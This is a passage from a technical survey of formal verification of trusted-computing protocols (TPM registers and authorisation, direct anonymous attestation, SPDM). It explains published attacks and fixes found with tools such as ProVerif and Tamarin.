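Suppose the valve controller has a TPM whose register starts at zero, and its bootloader, kernel and proof checker have the hashes *m₁*, *m₂* and *m₃*. Starting the controller produces three values in turn:

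*p₁* = H(0, *m₁*)

*p₂* = H(*p₁*, *m₂*)

*p₃* = H(*p₂*, *m₃*)

If the kernel loads a doctored checker with hash *m₃′*, the register holds *q* = H(*p₂*, *m₃′*) instead of *p₃*. To hide this, the doctored checker would need some *x* with H(*q*, *x*) = H(*p₂*, *m₃*), which is infeasible to find. Restarting the controller clears the register, but the startup code then measures everything again.

The quote command signs the register's value together with data that the caller supplies. If the caller supplies the attestation verifier's nonce *n*, the result is σ = Sign(*sk*, (*n*, *p₃*)). The attestation verifier computes the expected value of *p₃* from the approved hashes and compares it with the signed value.

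Extending a register requires no password. This is mostly harmless, because extra measurements can spoil a good value but can't repair a bad one. An attacker with access to the circuit board can do better by replacing a measurement on its way to the TPM. Boone's *TPM Genie* demonstrates that a device on the TPM's serial bus can undermine remote attestation. If physical access is plausible, the model should give the attacker control of that bus.

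### Keeping state changes in order

A digital envelope protocol shows why registers are hard to analyse. Alice gives Bob a secret, and he must be able to either open it or prove he has declined to, but not both. She first extends the register of his TPM with a random number *n* that he doesn't know. The TPM releases the secret only when the register holds H(H(0, *n*), *open*), and Bob proves a refusal with a quote of H(H(0, *n*), *refuse*). Restarting the TPM doesn't let him do both, because he cannot get back to H(0, *n*) without *n*.

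A simple translation into ProVerif's clauses would describe extension like this:

reached(*p*) ∧ attacker(*m*) ⇒ reached(H(*p*, *m*))

From reached(H(0, *n*)), ProVerif can derive both that the register reaches the "open" value and that it reaches the "refuse" value. Facts in this logic stay true once derived, so the derivation doesn't capture that Bob had to give up one value to get the other, and ProVerif finds a false attack. The clause can also be applied to its own output, producing ever longer register values without end.

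In *Formal analysis of protocols based on TPM state registers* (2011), Delaune, Kremer and colleagues addressed the first problem by recording what the attacker knows together with the register value at the time. The second problem remained, and a naive analysis with ProVerif still did not terminate. They therefore replaced the general clauses with a selected set of special cases and proved that this misses no attacks.

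*A Hybrid Analysis for Security Protocols with State* (2014) instead uses the protocol analyser CPSA for the messages in the envelope proof and the proof assistant PVS for the register. The key lemma, proved in PVS, is that if an earlier register value is not contained in a later one, and the later one contains some message, then somebody extended the register with that message in between.

Suppose Bob refuses and later opens the envelope. The "refuse" value is not part of the "open" value, which contains *n*, so someone must have extended the register with *n* after the refusal. But only Alice knows *n*, and she used it once, before Bob made his choice. The same argument rules out the opposite order. *Formal Support for Standardizing Protocols with State* (2015) describes a version of CPSA that supports state directly.

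Tamarin can represent a register with an ordinary fact, which a rule uses up:

```
rule Extend:
  [ PCR(sk, p), In(m) ]
  -->
  [ PCR(sk, h(<p, m>)) ]

rule Quote:
  [ PCR(sk, p), !Sk($D, sk), In(n) ]
  --[ Quoted($D, p, n) ]->
  [ PCR(sk, p), Out(sign(<n, p>, sk)) ]
```

Here *sk* is also the label that links the register to its chip. Extend removes the old value, so the model preserves the order of changes. Quote has to put the value back, or the register would disappear after one quote.

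The rule for restarting should set the register to zero and also measure the first program honestly. If it only set the register to zero, the attacker could send the three approved hashes and get a perfect quote for a doctored controller. Approved programs need their own rules so that the attacker cannot send measurements in their name. Tamarin's backward search can still loop, as with the monthly keys, so the modeller will probably need a helper lemma. Tamarin has built-in natural numbers for counters that only go up, as *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (2024) explains.

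Some protocols depend on more of the platform's state than the register. Those that use a dynamic root of trust, for example, let a running computer start a measured program in a protected environment without rebooting. *Automated verification of dynamic root of trust protocols (long version)* (2017) represents the whole platform in ProVerif as a single term, which includes the register, the processor's cache and whether interrupts are on. The attacker can't build such a term and can change the platform only through the operations in the model. Unlimited extension of the register was also a problem here, so the analysis uses a simplified TPM process.

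### Passwords in TPM 1.2

Most keys in TPM 1.2 have a 160-bit secret called authdata, which works like a password. To use a key, the caller sends the command with an HMAC, a hash that nobody can compute without a secret key. In the simpler of the two main protocols, OIAP, authdata is that key:

HMAC(*authdata*; H(*parameters*), *n*_TPM, *n*_user)

Both nonces change with every command. In the other protocol, OSAP, the two sides compute a session secret *s* from authdata and a pair of nonces, then use *s* as the HMAC key. The TPM authenticates its replies the same way. Researchers found at least three flaws in this scheme.

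In *Replay Attack in TCG Specification and Solution*, Bruschi, Cavallaro and colleagues used a model checker to show that OIAP is vulnerable to replay when several sessions are open. An attacker can hold back an authorised command while the user continues in another session. The old session's nonce stays valid because the TPM has received nothing that would change it, so the attacker can deliver the old command later. The paper also proposes a countermeasure.

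Chen and Ryan found that an attacker can guess weak authdata offline. The HMAC's other inputs travel unencrypted, so one recorded command is enough to test any guess. If the authdata comes from a six-digit PIN, there are only a million possibilities. The TPM's limit on failed attempts doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never sends the guesses to the TPM.

In *Towards a Verified Reference Implementation of a Trusted Platform Module*, Mukhamedov, Gordon and Ryan (2009) wrote working code for these protocols in F# and translated it automatically into a ProVerif model. They checked whether the attacker can distinguish the real authdata from an unrelated random value, and ProVerif found the guessing attack on both protocols.

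They then checked whether the TPM's encrypted sessions would prevent it, and found the specification ambiguous. It exempts from encryption the requests that open an OIAP or OSAP session, but doesn't make clear whether the replies are also exempt. If the TPM encrypts the replies, OSAP is safe, because the attacker lacks a nonce needed to compute *s*. OIAP is still vulnerable, because each later command carries an HMAC keyed directly with authdata.

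Mukhamedov and colleagues amended the encrypted sessions to protect both protocols, but ProVerif ran out of memory on the amended version. They simplified the model by making the attacker stronger. The attacker could read the user's stored session data, the user's software skipped some of its checks, and the TPM's session nonces were no longer fresh. ProVerif still proved the property, so it also holds against the weaker attacker in the original model. For this reason, strengthening the attacker is a good way to simplify a model.

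The third flaw, also found by Chen and Ryan, affects people who share authdata. Suppose two employees know the authdata of a storage key, and one creates a new key under it. In OSAP, she sends the new key's authdata XORed with SHA-1(*s*, *n*_TPM). Her colleague can record the nonces, use them with the shared authdata to compute *s*, and recover the new key's authdata. He can also pose as the TPM, because its replies depend on the same *s*. Chen and Ryan designed a replacement called SKAP and used ProVerif to prove authentication and secrecy properties that fail for the old protocols.

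### Policies in TPM 2.0

TPM 2.0 still supports passwords and HMACs. *Automated Proof for Authorization Protocols of TPM 2.0 in Computational Model* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2014) gave the first automated computational proof of TPM 2.0's authorisation protocols. TPM 2.0 also added enhanced authorisation, which lets a key's creator attach a policy to it.

Shao, Qin and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Analysis of Enhanced Authorization in the TPM 2.0*, give the example of a key with which Alice may sign only five times. The TPM encodes this policy much as it extends a register. The user opens a session whose digest starts at zero and then runs a command for each condition:

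*d₁* = H(0, "the command is Sign")

*d₂* = H(*d₁*, "the counter is below 5")

*d₃* = H(*d₂*, "Alice has signed this session's nonce")

The key's creator stored *d₃* with the key in advance, and the TPM allows the signature only if the session's digest matches *d₃*. An OR command can add alternatives. In the full example, Bob may certify the key only when a PCR has a given value.

The TPM checks some conditions immediately, such as the counter's value. It records others, such as which command the session permits, and checks them when the user uses the key. For a PCR, it checks the value immediately and records how many times the register has changed, then checks that this number is still the same when the user uses the key.

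Shao and colleagues modelled 19 commands, two of which are simplified stand-ins for creating and using any kind of object. TPM 2.0 had 109 commands at the time. They used SAPIC to translate their model into Tamarin's rules. The attacker is a user who can call every modelled command in any number of sessions but can't access the TPM's memory directly. The model has one PCR and one stored value that serves as a counter, and it leaves out the clock.

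Two properties must hold whenever the TPM lets someone use a key. The session must have run the commands in the key's policy in the right order, and the tests in the policy must have succeeded. Policies can be of any length, so the proof splits the first property into two lemmas. One covers the last link in the chain of commands, and the other shows that each link requires the one before it. Induction then extends the first property to every policy.

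Both properties hold if the TPM handles one command at a time, as a dedicated chip does. Tamarin proved most of the lemmas automatically, but the PCR lemma required 352 manual choices and a helper lemma showing that the register's change count only increases.

### A PIN limit that fails

Shao and colleagues also tested a property that the specification does not promise but an administrator might expect, namely that a counter still has the required value when the user uses the key. It fails, because the TPM doesn't check the counter again. This breaks a design in *Citizen Electronic Identities using TPM 2.0* (2014), which tries to limit a thief to three guesses at a PIN. Each guess requires the user to show that the counter is at *n*, raise it by one, and show that it is at *n* + 1. A thief can open two sessions and share each increase between them:

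| Step | Counter | What the thief does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Passes the "counter is 0" check in both sessions |
| 2 | 1 | Raises the counter once |
| 3 | 1 | Passes the "counter is 1" check in both sessions |
| 4 | 1 | Tries a different PIN in each session |

The thief can repeat this to get six guesses instead of three. Shao and colleagues suggest that the specification should treat counters like PCRs and check them again at the time of use. For the PIN design, they recommend the TPM's built-in protection against guessing.

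More problems appear if the TPM is a program on the main processor and runs commands in parallel. The PCR property then fails because of a race:

1. A policy command checks that the register has the right value.
2. Another command extends the register, which raises its change count.
3. The policy command notes the new count.

The counts match when the user applies the key, even though the register no longer holds the approved value. In a second race, the TPM updates a session's digest just before it records a restriction on the command's parameters. A command that arrives between these two steps passes the digest check while the restriction is still missing. Shao and colleagues consider a successful attack unlikely in practice but recommend that the TPM finish each command before it starts the next.

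These proofs don't cover quotes, since Shao and colleagues left the attestation and measurement commands for future work. The specification has also kept changing. In February 2026, the Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium behind it, published another set of corrections to the October 2014 revision, *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library Specification Version 2.0 Revision 1.16* (2026). A claim to have verified "TPM 2.0" should therefore name the commands, the revision and the corrections it covers.

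Protocol proofs can also depend on the TPM being correct. In their 2026 analysis of PRA-TLS, Sasaki and colleagues model the TPM's signatures with Tamarin's built-in signature functions, so their proof would not reveal a flaw in the TPM's own commands.

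## Proving anonymity and authentication: direct anonymous attestation

Unlike the valve's operator, who wants to know exactly which controller is answering her, the owner of a laptop may want it to stay anonymous. If the laptop signs all its evidence with one attestation key, her bank, her employer and a shop can compare signatures and discover that they came from the same laptop. The manufacturer could put the same key in every laptop, but then a single leak would make all of their evidence worthless.

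The TPM's designers first relied on a third party that knows each TPM and certifies temporary keys for it. This party has to take part in every transaction, and if it shares its records with the shop, the shop can identify the laptop. Brickell, Camenisch and Chen proposed direct anonymous attestation (DAA) in 2004 to avoid this. An issuer checks each TPM once and gives it a credential. The TPM can then prove to anyone that it has a credential from this issuer without revealing which credential. TPM 1.2 adopted their scheme, which uses RSA arithmetic, and TPM 2.0 switched to faster schemes based on elliptic curves.

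A DAA scheme divides the signer's work between the TPM, which keeps the secret, and the host (the rest of the laptop), which does most of the arithmetic. Malware may control the host, so the host must not be able to sign without the TPM.

### Joining the group

*A Symbolic Analysis of ECC-Based Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Whitefield, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes an elliptic-curve version, which is Mechanism 4 in the ISO/IEC 20008-2:2013 standard. [*x*]*P* means a point *P* on the curve added to itself *x* times. This is easy to compute, but nobody can feasibly work out *x* from *P* and [*x*]*P*.

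The issuer has a secret key made of two numbers, *x* and *y*, and publishes a matching public key. Each TPM has an endorsement key, a pair of encryption keys that the manufacturer installs and that identifies the chip. The issuer knows the public half. Joining takes four steps:

1. The issuer picks a nonce *n* and a one-time key *k*, encrypts both with the TPM's public endorsement key, and sends them to the host, which passes them to the TPM.
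2. The TPM decrypts them and derives a secret number *t* from a built-in seed. It sends back *Q* = [*t*]*P*, a proof that it knows *t*, and a keyed hash of these values made with *k*.
3. The issuer checks the hash and the proof. It picks a random *r*, computes *A* = [*r*]*P*, *B* = [*y*]*A* and *C* = [*x*]*A* + [*rxy*]*Q*, and sends these three points encrypted with the endorsement key.
4. The TPM decrypts them and computes *D* = [*t*]*B*. The host stores the credential (*A*, *B*, *C*, *D*).

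The proof in step 2 is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the issuer that the TPM knows *t* but reveals nothing else about *t*. The TPM picks a random number *u* and computes

*U* = [*u*]*P*

*v* = H(*P*, *Q*, *U*, issuer's public key, *n*)

*w* = *u* + *v*·*t*

The TPM sends *v* and *w*. The issuer computes [*w*]*P* − [*v*]*Q*, which for an honest TPM equals [*u*]*P* + [*vt*]*P* − [*vt*]*P* = *U*. It then checks that hashing this point with the other inputs gives *v*.

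The random *u* hides *t* inside *w*. Cheating is infeasible because the prover has to fix *U* before the hash determines *v*, and anyone who could answer two different values *v₁* and *v₂* for the same *U*, with responses *w₁* and *w₂*, could compute *t* = (*w₁* − *w₂*)/(*v₁* − *v₂*).

A valid credential satisfies *B* = [*y*]*A* and *C* = [*x*](*A* + *D*). Anyone can use a pairing to check both equations without knowing *x* or *y*. A pairing is a function that can test whether *B* is the same multiple of *A* as one public point is of another.

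### Signing without a name

Showing the same credential twice would identify the laptop, so the host picks a new random number *l* for each signature and multiplies all four points by it:

*R* = [*l*]*A*, *S* = [*l*]*B*, *T* = [*l*]*C*, *W* = [*l*]*D*

The new points satisfy the same equations, so they still form a valid credential. Without *l* or *t*, nobody can feasibly tell whether two such credentials came from the same original.

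The TPM now has to prove that it knows the *t* for which *W* = [*t*]*S*. It also receives a point *J* from the host, computes *K* = [*t*]*J*, and proves that both equations use the same *t*. To do this, it picks a random *z* and computes

*E₁* = [*z*]*J*, *E₂* = [*z*]*S*

*h* = H(*c*, *m*, *J*, *K*, *bsn*, *E₁*, *E₂*, *n*_T)

*s* = *z* + *h*·*t*

Here *m* is the message, *n*_T is a nonce from the TPM, and *c* is a hash of the randomised credential and the attestation verifier's nonce. The attestation verifier recovers *E₁* as [*s*]*J* − [*h*]*K* and *E₂* as [*s*]*S* − [*h*]*W*, checks that they hash to *h*, and checks the credential with the pairing.

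The remaining input, *bsn*, is the basename, which controls whether signatures are linkable. If the shop uses its own name as the basename, the host computes *J* by hashing that name. The laptop then produces the same *K* on every visit, so the shop can recognise it. The bank's basename gives a different *K*, so the bank and the shop cannot match their records. Without a basename, the host picks *J* at random, and even two signatures for the same shop are unlinkable.

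Anonymity makes it harder to exclude a compromised TPM. If its secret *t* becomes public, verifiers can put *t* on a list and reject any signature for which *W* = [*t*]*S*. The test also identifies every signature the TPM made in the past. Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues, in *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability*, doubt that owners could use such a list in practice, since they would have to extract the secret from their own TPM.

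Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID, a related scheme by Brickell and Li, can revoke a TPM without knowing its secret. Each entry on the revocation list is a point *Bᵢ* and a multiple *Nᵢ* of that point, taken from a revoked TPM's signature. A signer with secret *t* must prove that *Nᵢ* ≠ [*t*]*Bᵢ* for every entry, so signing gets slower as the list grows.

### Anonymity as an equivalence

In the unlinkability property for DAA, one system has a single TPM that signs twice, and the other has two TPMs that sign once each. The two systems are observationally equivalent if, whatever the attacker does, every step that one system can take has a matching step in the other, and no test the attacker can run gives different results on the two. A test can be any computation on the messages, such as decrypting one or comparing two.

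The modeller has to exclude differences that DAA reveals on purpose. If both signatures use the shop's basename, the attacker can compare the two values of *K*, which are equal in the system with one TPM and different in the system with two. An attacker who knows one TPM's *t* can also distinguish the systems by testing whether *W* = [*t*]*S*. The modeller should therefore require the property only for signatures with different basenames or none, from TPMs whose secrets have not leaked.

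In Tamarin, the modeller writes both systems as a single model and marks the terms that differ with the diff operator. For example, the second signature might use diff(*t₁*, *t₂*), which means *t₁* in one system and *t₂* in the other. Tamarin then checks that the steps of the two systems match. This check is stricter than observational equivalence, so it can fail on two systems that no attacker could distinguish.

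Secrecy is easier to check than equivalence because one run in which the attacker learns the secret is enough to refute secrecy. To prove equivalence, the tool must match the runs of two systems and consider every test the attacker could apply to them. For Whitefield and colleagues, Tamarin checked every property except unlinkability automatically, in 3 minutes for one version of their model and 10 minutes for another. When they tried to add unlinkability, which is an equivalence property, the number of states became too large to explore, so they built a third model with a simpler join and guided the proof by hand.

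Other researchers made different compromises. *A method for unbounded verification of privacy-type properties* (2017) treats joining and signing as separate protocols because together they involve three parties. In *Formal analysis of anonymity in ECC-based Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes* (2011), Smyth, Ryan and Chen used ProVerif to prove anonymity for an elliptic-curve scheme, but their model left out joining. They also assumed that attackers gain nothing by re-randomising a credential, though a real attacker could try this.

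### Two early flaws

The first automated analysis of DAA required a way to represent zero-knowledge proofs in a symbolic model. *Zero-Knowledge in the Applied Pi-calculus and Automated Verification* (Backes, Maffei and Unruh, 2007) represents these proofs with equations and translates them into a form that ProVerif can handle. It applies the method to the original RSA-based scheme and shows that attackers cannot distinguish two DAA signatures.

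They also found a flaw in the join protocol that let an attacker with a TPM's leaked endorsement key impersonate that TPM. They fixed it by including the TPM's identity in the zero-knowledge proof.

Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2007), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, found a way for corrupt administrators to break the RSA scheme's privacy. A TPM in this scheme computes a pseudonym from a basename both when it joins and when it signs. The issuer knows which TPM is joining, so if the shop and the issuer use the same basename, they can compare pseudonyms and identify the laptop's owner. One company may well play both roles and use its own name as the basename for both.

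Smyth and colleagues fixed this by adding a bit to the hash input, so that joining uses H(0, *bsn*) and signing uses H(1, *bsn*). They later used ProVerif to show that the revised scheme preserves privacy.

### One leaked key and two laptops

Whitefield and colleagues built the first Tamarin model of the elliptic-curve standard, with 23 rules and more than 1,300 lines. In the model, the TPM and the host are separate parties that communicate over a channel the attacker cannot access. The attacker controls the rest of the network and can obtain the issuer's secret key, a TPM's endorsement key or its secret *t*.

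They gave Tamarin the results of the curve arithmetic as equations. In one, [*w*]*P* − [*v*]*Q* reduces to *U* when *w* and *v* have exactly the form an honest TPM gives them. Some of these equations are very long with every term written out, and one has 34 operators on its left-hand side even after simplification.

For joining, they obtained these results:

| Property | No keys leaked | One TPM's endorsement key leaked |
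|---|---|---|
| Aliveness: the TPM has taken part in the protocol | Holds | Holds |
| Agreement: the TPM and the issuer agree on each other and on the data | Holds | Fails |
| One-to-one agreement: each completed join matches a separate run | Fails | Fails |
| Secrecy of the credential | Holds | Fails |

One-to-one agreement fails even without a leak because the message that delivers the credential contains nothing fresh, so an attacker can replay it. The other failures come from an attack that resembles the one Backes and colleagues found. Suppose an attacker has extracted the endorsement key of laptop1's TPM, while laptop2 is honest:

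| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The issuer starts a join with laptop1 and sends *n* and *k*, encrypted for laptop1's TPM |
| 2 | The attacker decrypts them and encrypts them again for laptop2's TPM |
| 3 | Laptop2's TPM computes *Q* from its own secret, proves that it knows the secret, and adds a keyed hash made with *k* |
| 4 | The attacker forwards this reply, and the issuer accepts it as laptop1's |
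| 5 | The issuer sends *A*, *B* and *C*, encrypted for laptop1's TPM |
| 6 | The attacker decrypts them, keeps a copy, and encrypts them again for laptop2's TPM |
| 7 | Laptop2's TPM computes *D*, and its host accepts the credential |

The issuer now believes that laptop1 has joined, but laptop2 has the credential. The issuer's checks in step 4 both succeed. The keyed hash shows only that somebody with *k* wrote the reply, and the attacker gave *k* to laptop2. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the sender knows the secret behind *Q*, but not which TPM the sender is.

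To fix this, Whitefield and colleagues add the TPM's public endorsement key to the hash:

*v* = H(endorsement key, *P*, *Q*, *U*, issuer's public key, *n*)

Laptop2's TPM now puts its own key into *v*, while the issuer checks the result with laptop1's key. The values differ, so the join stops at step 4. Tamarin confirmed that the change prevents the attack.

Whitefield and colleagues conclude that once one TPM is compromised, the issuer cannot reliably authenticate any other. The practical damage is probably more limited. The attacker doesn't learn laptop2's secret, so it cannot sign on laptop2's behalf. The stolen credential should not reveal who signed a message, because the issuer knows the same three points and DAA is supposed to keep signers anonymous even from the issuer. But the issuer's records are wrong, and a laptop that the issuer would have refused can join under another laptop's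 identity.

The fix also does not prevent a more serious attack. An attacker with laptop1's endorsement key can ignore laptop2, invent a secret *t* and complete the join as laptop1, using laptop1's public key in the hash as the new rule requires. The attacker then has a fake TPM in software whose signatures look like those of any other member. Changing the hash cannot prevent this because the endorsement key is the issuer's only evidence that a chip is genuine. If the valve's operator accepted anonymous evidence, she would have to trust that nobody had extracted a key from any TPM in the group, much as in Version C.

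Whitefield and colleagues also point out that an attacker can keep a TPM busy by sending it messages to sign, because the signing protocol doesn't authenticate requests.

*Formal Analysis and Implementation of a TPM 2.0-based Direct Anonymous Attestation Scheme* (2020), by largely the same team, models the individual TPM commands. It covers an extended scheme in which the TPM can also certify its other keys and report its register values anonymously, so the evidence describes the laptop's software as well as showing that its TPM is genuine. The join step in this scheme needs the same fix. The team also wrote an open-source C++ implementation and measured its performance with hardware and software TPMs.

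### Definitions that accept broken schemes

A computational proof shows that a scheme meets a mathematical definition of security, but several early definitions of DAA security were faulty. Bernhard and colleagues found a flaw in the 2004 definition, which compares the real protocol with an ideal version run by a trusted party. The ideal version gave users no way to check whether two signatures are linked. A scheme's security proof would therefore hold with any linking test, even one that always outputs "linked".

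*Simplified Security Notions of Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Chen and Li, 2008) defines security through games that an attacker tries to win. In the forgery game, the attacker wins by producing a valid signature that no honest signer has already output. A useless scheme can meet this definition. If the signature on every message is H(*t*), for example, anyone who has seen one signature can attach it to any other message, but this doesn't win the game because the signature isn't new. ISO/IEC 20008-2 cites the paper for its security properties, and Whitefield and colleagues based their privacy properties on it.

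Bernhard and colleagues wrote a more careful set of games. To keep them manageable, they treated the TPM and the host as one party and argued informally that security would carry over when the two are separate. That argument has a gap. In their proof, a simulated TPM has to answer requests without *t*. A corrupt host can send it two points *B* and *D* for which *D* ≠ [*t*]*B*. A real TPM would not produce a proof that they match, but the simulated one cannot check whether they do, so the host can tell it from a real TPM.

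*One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, uses a security definition in the universal composability framework, which returns to the idea of a trusted party. A protocol is secure if no outside observer can distinguish it from an ideal version run by that party, even while running other protocols alongside it. The protocol therefore remains secure as part of a larger system. This kind of definition also allows for an attacker who controls the host while the TPM stays honest, which is the situation TPMs are meant to handle.

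Bernhard and colleagues preferred separate games because they found it hard to tell whether a single ideal version includes every property people want. The 2004 definition supports their view, since its flaw went unnoticed through years of scrutiny. But the 2008 games had serious flaws too, so separating the properties doesn't guarantee a correct definition either.

### What each kind of proof misses

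Mechanism 4 has a flaw that its Tamarin model could not reveal. Elliptic curves have a zero point *O*, which stays the same when multiplied by any number, and the standard doesn't forbid a credential whose four points are all *O*. With this credential, both pairing checks reduce to *O* = *O*, and *W* = [*t*]*S* holds for every *t*. A program without a TPM can therefore choose any *t* and sign as a member of the group. Rejecting credentials whose first point is *O* fixes the flaw.

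Whitefield and colleagues' model has no zero point, and its equation for checking credentials accepts only points in the form an honest issuer gives them. They also didn't state unforgeability as a lemma, because symbolic models assume perfect cryptography.

Camenisch and colleagues describe another problem of this kind in TPM 2.0. A host can choose any point *G* and have the TPM begin a proof with it. The TPM returns *E* = [*z*]*G* and later *s* = *z* + *c*·*t*, where *c* is a hash that the host knows. The host can then compute

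[*t*]*G* = [1/*c*]([*s*]*G* − *E*)

The laptop never receives *t* directly, but enough of these results make *t* easier to find, which may reduce the security of a 256-bit curve from 128 bits to 85. Malware that takes over the laptop can also identify the laptop's old signatures by choosing *G* = *S* and checking whether the result equals *W*.

The same paper explains why the published proof that a host cannot sign without its TPM was wrong. The host can ask the TPM to hash many messages before choosing one to sign, and the proof works only if the simulated TPM guesses which one. Xi and colleagues had proposed adding a nonce from the TPM to each signature, which makes a valid proof possible. But a malicious TPM could then covertly encode its identity or secret key in the nonce.

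To prevent this, Camenisch and colleagues have the TPM commit to its nonce by sending a hash of it before the host picks a second nonce. The signature contains the XOR of the two nonces, which is random if either party is honest. The host also adds its own secret to *t*, so signatures stay anonymous even if the TPM is malicious. A symbolic model would usually miss the hidden message because it treats every new nonce as random.

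The computational proofs do not cover how the issuer authenticates a TPM, the step where the symbolic analyses found attacks. Bernhard and colleagues leave this step out of their main model, while Camenisch and colleagues assume that the TPM's public key reaches the issuer authenticated by the endorsement key. The attack on laptop1 and laptop2 happens during this step, so a complete argument for DAA also needs a symbolic or computational proof of it.

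### Changes to the standards

Attacks on early versions of TPM 2.0 led to changes that ISO adopted in a separate standard, ISO/IEC 11889:2015. The host now sends the TPM a string and one coordinate of the point *J*, instead of the whole point. The TPM computes the other coordinate by hashing the string, so the host cannot choose *J* freely. The issuer now computes *D* and proves that it is correct, so the TPM doesn't have to multiply *B* by its secret during the join.

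These changes make TPM 2.0 incompatible with Mechanism 4 of the 2013 standard, so a proof about one doesn't automatically apply to the other. Whitefield and colleagues left the 2015 version for future work. Camenisch and colleagues reported that the Trusted Computing Group had accepted some of their proposed changes for its next revision and was reviewing the rest.

A draft by Birkholz, Newton and colleagues (2022) adds a DAA Issuer to the roles in the IETF's attestation architecture and specifies how it interacts with the existing ones. Because an attestation verifier that accepts anonymous evidence cannot check which device signed it, the verifier has to trust the issuer to admit only genuine devices.

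## Analysing all modes of a protocol together: SPDM

Splitting a protocol to make its analysis manageable, as some modellers did with DAA, is risky because a proof about one part doesn't cover attacks that combine messages from several parts. For example, researchers proved each mode of the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) secure separately, then combined the modes in one model and found a critical attack.

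### Three ways to start a session

SPDM lets the hardware components of a computer identify themselves to each other, report what firmware they run and set up encrypted sessions. DMTF, an industry standards body whose members include AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, publishes it. The groups behind PCI and Compute Express Link, two standards for connecting processors to other components, have adopted SPDM. It is also part of NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs, the subject of *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). In February 2026 the SPDM specifications became an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

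In SPDM, the party that starts the conversation is the requester, and the other is the responder. If the operator's server attests the valve controller, the server is the requester. They first agree on a protocol version and algorithms. The server can then send a nonce and ask for measurements, which the controller returns with an optional signature. A device can therefore report its measurements over SPDM without anyone authenticating them.

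The two sides can also set up a session, in one of three modes:

| Mode | What the two sides need beforehand | How the responder proves its identity | How the requester proves its identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Certificates from an authority they trust | It signs the messages so far | It signs too, but only if the responder asks |
| Pre-shared public keys | Each other's public keys, installed at the factory | As above | As above |
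| Pre-shared symmetric key | One secret key that both know | It uses the key to compute an HMAC | It does the same |

The first two modes use a Diffie–Hellman exchange. The requester sends a KEY_EXCHANGE message containing *gᵃ*, the responder answers with *gᵇ*, and both compute *gᵃᵇ*, which an eavesdropper can't do. The requester then sends a FINISH message to confirm the result. The symmetric mode instead uses the messages PSK_EXCHANGE and PSK_FINISH, where PSK stands for "pre-shared key".

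All three modes derive their keys from an initial secret *k* in the same way. In the symmetric mode, *k* is the pre-shared key, and in the others it is *gᵃᵇ*. Slightly simplified, the requester's keys are

*h* = HMAC(0; *k*)

*e* = HKDF(*h*, "req", transcript)

*f* = HKDF(*e*, "finished")

HKDF is a key derivation function, and the transcript is the record of the messages so far. The requester uses *f* to compute an HMAC of the transcript and includes the result in its finish message, which it can encrypt with *e*.

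In the symmetric mode, a correct value for this HMAC shows that the requester knows the pre-shared key. In the certificate mode, it shows only that the finish message came from whoever started the exchange, who could be anyone.

### Separate proofs

Cremers, Dax and Naska built the first formal models of SPDM (*Formal Analysis of SPDM*, 2023). They worked from almost 200 pages of prose with no explicit state machines, so they had to reconstruct them by comparing the text with DMTF's code and asking people at Intel involved in SPDM. The work took six to seven person-months.

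The analysis split SPDM into four Tamarin models, one for attestation outside a session and one for each session mode. Tamarin proved authentication, the integrity of signed measurements and the secrecy of the handshake keys in less than five minutes per property. Proving forward secrecy, which protects old session keys if an attacker learns later ones, required a restricted model in which each step could happen only once per session.

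One property failed by design, because if the responder doesn't ask the requester to authenticate in the certificate mode, an attacker can complete the exchange and learn the session's keys. This is acceptable as long as the responder knows that the requester is anonymous.

The researchers split the protocol because Tamarin couldn't process all of it at once. They warned that their models would miss attacks that cross between modes, and they thought no existing method could do a complete analysis.

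General theorems for combining separate proofs didn't help with SPDM. For example, one doesn't apply if the parts share a cryptographic function, and all of SPDM's modes use HMAC. Tamarin can't combine proofs either, so the proofs for a model of the whole protocol had to start from scratch.

### The complete model

A 2024 paper by Cremers and colleagues presents that model, which took another three to four person-months to build. The model lets any number of devices run any number of sessions in any of the three modes.

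| | Separate models | Complete model |
|---|---|---|
| Tamarin rules | 22 to 41 per model | 71 |
| Lines of code | About 800 to 1,800 per model | About 3,800 |
| Proof steps for mutual authentication with certificates | 53 | 261 |

Of the 71 rules, 29 cover the three key exchanges. The final version has 42 lemmas, including 14 helper lemmas. Tamarin proves the main properties in under three hours on a machine with 756 gigabytes of memory.

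The attack turned up before that final version, when the researchers tried to prove mutual authentication for the symmetric mode. Leaving out the session numbers, the property is

∀ *s*, *T*, *r*, *i*: Commit(*s*, *T*, *r*)@*i* ⇒ ∃ *r′*, *j*: *j* < *i* ∧ *r′* ≠ *r* ∧ Running(*s*, *T*, *r′*)@*j*

If a party in role *r* finishes with secret *s* and transcript *T*, a party in the other role must already have been running the protocol with the same secret and transcript. Tamarin found a run that violates this requirement, in which the responder finished although no requester had taken part.

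### The mode switch

The responder is supposed to follow one of two paths:

```
start --KEY_EXCHANGE--> keys stored --FINISH-----> session open
start --PSK_EXCHANGE--> keys stored --PSK_FINISH-> session open,

requester authenticated
```

But the responder didn't record which exchange had produced its keys. The two "keys stored" states were therefore really one state, with two ways in and two ways out. An attacker could enter by the first path and leave by the second:

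| Step | What the attacker does | What the valve controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends KEY_EXCHANGE with its own *gᵃ* | Replies with *gᵇ* and stores *e* and *f*, derived from *gᵃᵇ* |
| 2 | Computes the same *e* and *f* | Waits |
| 3 | Sends PSK_FINISH with an HMAC made with *f*, encrypted with *e* | Decrypts the message and checks the HMAC with its stored keys |
| 4 | Enters the session | Concludes that the sender knows the pre-shared key |

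The transcript should have exposed the attack, because in the symmetric mode it includes PSK_EXCHANGE and the reply to it. Neither message was sent in this run, but the controller and the attacker both left those places empty, so their HMACs matched.

An attacker who can send messages to the controller can give it commands while posing as the operator's server, without a secret key or false certificate. The controller would still require a valid proof before opening the valve. The attack also doesn't reveal the controller's signing key, so it doesn't let the attacker forge signed measurements. A device that carries out commands from any authenticated requester would be more vulnerable.

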